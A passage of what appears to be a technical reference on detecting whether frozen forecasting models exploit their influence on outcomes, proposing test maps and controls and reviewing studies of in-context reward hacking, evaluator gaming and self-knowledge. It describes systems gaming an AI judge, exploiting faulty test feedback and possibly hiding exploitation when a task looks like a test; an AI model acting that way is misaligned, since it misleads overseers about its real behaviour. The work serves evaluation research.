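Freezing a trained model's weights stops three of the four causes from acting. Nobody can refit the model to new outcomes, reward it for its effects or replace it with a copy of a better-scoring rival. Any of these may have left a habit in the weights, but a habit learned under one influence map doesn't contain the right answer for a different one. If a frozen model is given a description of a new map and immediately changes its forecast to suit it, the change has to come from the model's own processing.

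The rest of the system has to stay fixed along with the weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to optimise a language-model system: changing its weights, selecting among several candidate answers, and revising its instructions or stored memory. Freezing the weights rules out only the first. In a production system that Wahi describes, new instructions raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The instructions copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

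Selecting among a model's answers could make an honest forecaster look like an exploiter. Suppose software draws ten candidate forecasts from the model and publishes the one with the lowest expected loss, taking into account each forecast's influence on the outcome. In the main example, the published forecasts would lean towards 1 even though the model has no such aim. Researchers therefore need to keep the instructions constant, clear the memory and record the model's first answer.

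### Changing the influence map

The central test is to take a model trained under the map from the main example, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and tell it that the map is now f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The fixed point moves from 0.6 to 0.4, and the report with the lowest expected loss moves from 1 to 0. A model with a fixed habit keeps its old report. A model that represents its influence but reports honestly moves to 0.4, and one that pursues low loss moves to 0. This test and its controls are proposals, and both they and the calculations on small examples are this reference's own.

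The test also separates two models that look equally honest under the old map. Both report 0.6, but one computes the fixed point each time, while the other repeats an answer it learned in retraining. Under the new map, the first model reports 0.4 and the second still reports 0.6, which is now wrong.

Researchers don't need to publish forecasts or wait for outcomes. In the policy gradient example, it took about 940 outcomes per report to see that 0.65 had a lower loss than 0.55. Here the predicted forecasts are at least 0.2 apart, so a few dozen answers to each version of the question should be enough unless the answers vary widely. Researchers should look at the individual answers as well as their average, because an average of 0.2 could come from a model that always reports 0.2 or from one that reports 0.4 half the time and 0 the other half.

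A series of maps gives a sharper test than a single change. With f(p) = a + 0.5p, the honest report is 2a, and the expected loss of any report is a + (0.5 − 2a)p. This loss is lowest at p = 0 when a is below 0.25 and at p = 1 when a is above 0.25. If researchers raise a from 0.24 to 0.26, an honest forecaster moves from 0.48 to 0.52, while one that pursues low loss jumps from 0 to 1. Few other explanations predict a jump at that point. However, when a is 0.24, reporting 0 instead of 0.48 lowers the expected loss by less than 0.01, so a model that calculates only roughly might jump at a value of a slightly below or above 0.25.

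These answers are useful evidence only if the model has understood the map, because a model that hasn't understood it can't use it, whatever its aims. Researchers can check by asking the model, in a separate conversation, how likely the event would be if a newspaper printed a forecast of 0.4, and again for forecasts of 0 and 1. Under the new map, the right answers are 40%, 20% and 70%.

Researchers can follow up with two maps from the earlier comparison of forecasters. The map 0.48 + 0.2p changes the slope but not the fixed point, and the map 0.9 − 0.5p reveals a model that aims to make the event happen.

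### Taking the influence away

As a control, the experimenter can tell the model that nobody will read its forecast and that the event then has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster and one that pursues low loss should both report 0.5, because neither forecast can affect the event. If a model reports 0 in the central test but 0.5 here, its exaggeration depends on having readers. If it still gives extreme forecasts without readers, the cause is more likely to be overconfidence or habit.

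Even if the prompt says that nobody will read the answer, the model may answer as if someone will, since someone has evidently asked for it. Another control is to fix what readers do, which removes the forecast's influence, as the conditional forecasts of Boeken and colleagues do. In the hospital example, the prompt could say that every patient will get the extra care whatever the forecast. The risk of death is then 20%, and both kinds of forecaster should report 20%.

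Researchers can also give the model a kind of influence that it didn't meet in training. If it learned from newspapers and bank runs, they could describe a city whose computers send out gritting lorries according to the forecast chance of icy roads, keeping the same properties in the map from forecast to outcome. A habit tied to newspapers and banks might not appear in the new setting, whereas a model that calculates from the description would still exploit its influence. An invented channel is the safest choice because it is difficult to know what a large language model has never read about. A model that exploits its influence only in the familiar setting may have a habit, or it may have failed to see that the two situations are alike.

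### Feedback within one conversation

A frozen model can still adapt to its context, the text available to it when it answers. Suppose a model makes ten forecasts in one conversation and sees the outcome and the loss after each. By the tenth, its forecasts might have drifted towards 1 because lower losses had followed the higher ones, much as they would under a policy gradient. This could happen even if the model initially treated the outcomes as independent of its forecasts. Wahi cites 2024 work by Pan and colleagues as showing that models can exploit a flawed reward in this way with no change to their weights.

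*COBALT* (2026) calls this in-context reward hacking and tests for it in programming tasks by giving models feedback from faulty test cases. The models could change only their own code, not the tests. Even the latest models showed considerable in-context reward hacking in response to the wrong feedback.

Researchers disagree about whether models learn from rewards in their context or just pick up patterns there. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models all their earlier answers to a task, with a numerical reward for each. The answers improved as the list grew, and Song and colleagues concluded that the models were doing reinforcement learning without further training.

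In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from the rewards shown in their prompts. They gave models programming problems and simulated science tasks, and listed the models' earlier attempts with true rewards, reversed rewards, random rewards or none. The models improved in all four conditions. Even when the best attempts had the lowest rewards, the results were close to those with true rewards and well above those of a model that saw no earlier attempts.

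They then kept the list of attempts the same and changed only the rewards, testing six models on 60 programming problems. Of the 360 combinations of model and problem, only 14 improved with true rewards and did better than with both random and reversed rewards. Another 133 improved with true rewards but did no better than with at least one of the false versions, and 213 didn't improve. The count of 14 is slightly strict because ties went into the second group.

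The models did a lot of copying. When one model was shown ten earlier programs without their rewards, the share of its new programs that matched one of the ten rose from 16.3% to 34.3%. Matches to the worst of the ten increased more than matches to the best. Adding the true rewards shifted the copying only slightly towards the better programs.

All six models were small or mid-sized, and they received only raw attempts and rewards. A larger model, or one that first wrote notes about what had worked, might make better use of the rewards. Whichever side is right, the safest procedure for the central test is to score one answer in a new conversation that contains no earlier forecasts or losses. If the prompt illustrates the map by saying what a forecast of 1 would do, the model may copy the 1.

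To study feedback within a conversation, researchers can reverse the losses, as Kwon and colleagues reversed the rewards. In the main example, a model that learns from its losses would then drift towards 0 instead of 1, while a model that copies its earlier forecasts would stay near them.

### Telling a model what its answer is for

The sentence that tells a model about its influence may also suggest what kind of answer the researchers want. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, found that one sentence about purpose can change a model's answers even when the task stays the same. They asked GPT-4o-mini to read transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls and score each company's business sentiment for a particular month. A second version of the prompt added that the score would later help predict the company's stock return for that month.

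To measure the difference, they calculated the return from buying the 20% of companies with the highest scores and selling the 20% with the lowest. They did this separately for months before and after October 2023, when the model's knowledge ended.

| Prompt | Monthly return before the cutoff | Monthly return after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a sentiment score | 1.07% | 2.24% |
| Also says that the score will help predict returns | 1.55% | 2.27% |

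The extra sentence made the scores more predictive only for months when the model could already have known what happened to the stock. One example of GPT-5's written reasoning suggests how this works. Cao and colleagues asked it about First Republic Bank for April 2023, just before the bank failed. With the plain prompt, it relied on the transcript and gave a mildly positive score of 0.3. With the extra sentence, it mentioned the bank's 1 May failure and gave a score of −0.55.

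The scores shifted about as much when the conversation left out the sentence and only began with a general question about whether sentiment scores predict returns. Cao and colleagues also tried keeping the sentence and telling the model to check its score for hindsight, which reduced the shift by about 45%.

None of this is performative, because a score written afterwards can't change a past stock return. Cao and colleagues describe the model as changing from a measuring device into an optimiser. A simpler reading is that the model treated the extra sentence as part of the request and tried to be useful. A forecaster might do the same in the central test. A prompt that gives the influence map and specifies that the model will be scored by squared error looks like a mathematics problem whose answer is 0.

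To test whether a model is following the request or pursuing its own aim, researchers can change the request while keeping the same map from the published forecast p to the event's probability. They can ask for a forecast that will be accurate after publication, or for the one with the lowest expected loss. If the map is 0.2 + 0.5p, an obedient model answers 0.4 to the first request and 0 to the second, while a model that pursues low loss whatever the request answers 0 to both.

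The audit experiment is a reason to be cautious even about that result. Some of the hindsight remained after a direct instruction to remove it, although the model had nothing to gain by keeping it. Similarly, a forecast could stay slightly too low after a request for accuracy because the model failed to ignore some information. That would be harder to argue if the forecasts were exactly 0 across many wordings of the request.

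### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a frozen model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Ideally they would find where the model represents the influence map, alter that representation and see whether the forecast changes as expected.

The closest existing example is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a study of a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network had no built-in planning procedure. The researchers first used probes, simple classifiers that read particular facts from the activations, and found representations of planned moves. They then watched the plans form and altered them, which changed what the network did. The plans appeared in training at about the same time as the network began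 to benefit from extra time to compute before moving.

That network represents how its own moves will affect the boxes, which resembles a forecaster representing how its report will affect depositors. But it learned to do this by playing one game with fixed rules. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews this work and a study that found a chess network looking up to three moves ahead, and calls the results "task-specific and horizon-bound".

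Most of the evidence from language models concerns whether a model plans its own next words. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans only if its representation of a future word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier text that fits it. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family, only models with at least 14 billion parameters chose the right article consistently. Switching off the features that represented "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, amplifying these features made "an" more likely.

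Finding a representation doesn't prove that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked models to complete rhyming couplets and used probes at the end of the first line to look for the coming rhyme. They found it in the largest models of all three families tested, Gemma, Qwen and Llama. They then replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, almost none did. Those models got the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead.

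A failed intervention can also mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent that moved towards a goal. The researchers took activations from a version of the task in which the agent or its goal was in a different position, and put them into the original. Replacing the activations in a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in all layers at once always did. A team that tried only single layers might have concluded that the agent ignored the goal's position. However, replacing every layer is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is close to giving the model a different prompt.

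The methods of these studies apply to forecasting better than their results do. A planned rhyme is part of the model's own text, usually about eight words or word fragments ahead. An influence map describes how people will react to the text and links every possible forecast to a probability, so it may not have a single location that researchers can find and alter. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that models plan a short way ahead for text governed by grammar and further ahead for finding a path, so finding little planning in couplets is weak evidence about forecasts.

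What a successful intervention shows depends on the change it makes. Suppose researchers take the activations that represent the map 0.2 + 0.5p and put them into a model that has just read about 0.3 + 0.5p. An honest forecaster would change its report from 0.6 to 0.4, and one that minimizes expected loss would change its report from 1 to 0, so any response shows that the model uses the map. If they use activations for 0.48 + 0.2p instead, the honest forecaster still reports 0.6, while the other drops from 1 to 0.63. Both need the slope to work out their reports, but the honest forecaster reports the fixed point, which is 0.6 for both the original map and the new one.

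### Asking the model

Asking a model whether it would exploit its influence would be much easier than testing it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well such answers predict behaviour. They measured what 12 versions of language models did in nine sets of tests, covering behaviour such as giving in to pressure from users, exploiting flawed rewards and lying. They then asked each model how often it would behave that way in various situations, and correlated its answers with what it had done. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 no relationship.

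When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were describing AI assistants in general. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. The largest models were not detectably better at describing themselves.

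An earlier study found more self-knowledge in a narrower task. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict simple properties of their own answers, such as whether an answer would be an even number. They also trained other models on the same facts about the first model. Each model predicted its own answers better than the others did, with Llama 70B beating GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama's answers. The advantage didn't extend to more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

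The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of question. Binder and colleagues asked about one answer to one prompt, which a model might be able to compute internally, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates over many situations, which no single computation contains. The question "What would you forecast if the map were 0.2 + 0.5p?" is of the first kind, so a trained model might answer it correctly. But researchers can just give the model that map and see what it forecasts.

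#### Checking explanations by experiment

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that does this sort of check on a large scale. It looks for surprising answers from a language model, proposes causes, edits the prompt to test each one and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misread it only once in 30, which shows that the misleading names were a cause of the error.

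The researchers used these results to test three tools that describe a model's activations in words or labelled features. A second AI model predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with the help of one tool. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their descriptions often included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. One tool's descriptions included the connection explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

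This is evidence against trusting a tool's description of why a forecaster reports 0, but not against altering activations and watching the result. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because using them would have come too close to running the experiment. They also trained models to predict how edits would affect the models' own behaviour. Accuracy improved substantially, but another model trained on the same data did equally well, so they found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

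A model's written reasoning has similar weaknesses. Karvonen and colleagues found cases in which it didn't reflect what had changed the answer. It can still reveal what information a model had, as when GPT-5 named the date of First Republic's failure. If a forecaster writes that publishing 0 would give it an expected loss of 0.20 and publishing 0.4 would give it 0.24, it has worked out the effect of its own report. Researchers can test whether this calculation determines the forecast by changing the map and checking whether the two change together. They can then repeat the test with written reasoning turned off, since a model may take its influence into account without mentioning it.

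### Missing skills, memorised rules and suspicion

A model that reports 0.4 in the central test may be honest, or it may be unable to find the report with the lowest loss. Researchers can test its ability by presenting the same problem as a puzzle with no forecast in it and asking which number gives the lowest expected squared error. If the model answers 0 to the puzzle but 0.4 when asked for a forecast, it can find the lowest-loss report but doesn't give it as its forecast. If it fails the puzzle, its forecast of 0.4 doesn't show what a more capable successor would do.

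A model that follows a memorised rule can also give every answer expected of one that pursues low loss. For example, reporting 1 if the fixed point is above one half and 0 if it is below gives the lowest loss for both maps in the central test. This rule fails for f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p, where it gives 1 and the best report is 0.63. It also fails for f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, where the fixed point is 0.4, the rule gives 0 and the best report is 0.425. The second map is little help in detecting exploitation, because the honest report and the best one are so close, but it clearly distinguishes calculating the best report from following this rule.

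A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to control for. It might make the model behave better than usual, for example by giving an honest forecast that it wouldn't give in real use, or worse, by finding the exploit because it thinks the researchers want it to. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls couldn't detect such awareness, so it might explain the low rates of bad behaviour among some of the largest models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, developers have used tools that read activations to look for awareness that a model doesn't mention, but nobody has a way to check the tools' output.

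An explicit formula for the influence map is an obvious sign of a test, because real forecasting questions don't come with one. Researchers could replace it with an ordinary-looking record of past forecasts and how often the event followed. This brings back the risk of copying, so the past forecasts should be spread evenly from 0 to 1. Researchers can then compare results across several versions, ranging from obviously artificial to close to normal use. Exploitation that appears only in the artificial versions may mean that the model is treating the task as a puzzle, while exploitation that appears only in the realistic ones may mean that it hides this behavior when the task looks like a test.

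### Trying the tests on models of known origin

Before applying these tests to a model whose history is unclear, researchers could try them on models they had built in known ways, some to exploit their own influence and others not to. The table gives the forecasts expected from each model if it learns only what its training requires.

| How researchers train the model | Main map | New map, 0.2 + 0.5p | No readers, 50% chance |
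|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining under the main map | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Policy gradient under the main map | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary updates and selection by loss under the main map | Above 0.6 | Same as under the main map | Same as under the main map |
| Training to give the honest forecast for many described maps | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Reward for low loss under many described maps | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

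A language model might not follow the table, because it already has abilities and habits from earlier training. A policy gradient under a single map could teach the model to report 1 or lead it to start calculating. The calibration would show which of these happens and how often, which nobody can work out from the arithmetic.

The model in the last row is only a stand-in for one that starts pursuing its influence after training on historical data, because nobody knows how to produce such a model on purpose. The researchers would also need to build several models of each kind, with different random starts and amounts of training. The people who run the tests shouldn't know which model is which. Even if they identified 20 models of one kind without a mistake, the true error rate for that kind could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

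Tools that work on models purpose-built to have a secret or a hidden goal may not work on other models. Karvonen and colleagues note that the kinds of tools that failed in their study had worked well in earlier studies of purpose-built models. Such narrow training can leave traces in the activations that are unrelated to the current prompt, and these traces are easy to spot. The behaviours in their own study had arisen without deliberate training, and ordinary features of the prompt caused them. They also cite a 2026 study by Szablewski and colleagues, which found that results from purpose-built models depend strongly on how researchers trained them.

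Tests that use only forecasts should be less prone to this problem than tests that read activations, but they can still have it. A model that has seen thousands of influence maps in training will recognise one more easily than a commercial chatbot would. Researchers could reduce this difference by training some of the models on ordinary stories that describe influence, mixed with a lot of unrelated material, and then testing them on kinds of influence that the stories didn't include.

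Even perfectly calibrated tests would show only what a model does now, not how it learned to do it. The policy gradient in the table leads to a habit of reporting 1, and an outer loop with strong enough selection could produce the same habit, so the two models' forecasts would be identical under every map. A model that reports 0 under the new map and 0.63 under 0.48 + 0.2p could also have several histories. It might have learned to calculate through reward, through selection across varied settings or by applying a general ability to plan. Researchers need training records, earlier checkpoints or new training runs to tell these histories apart.
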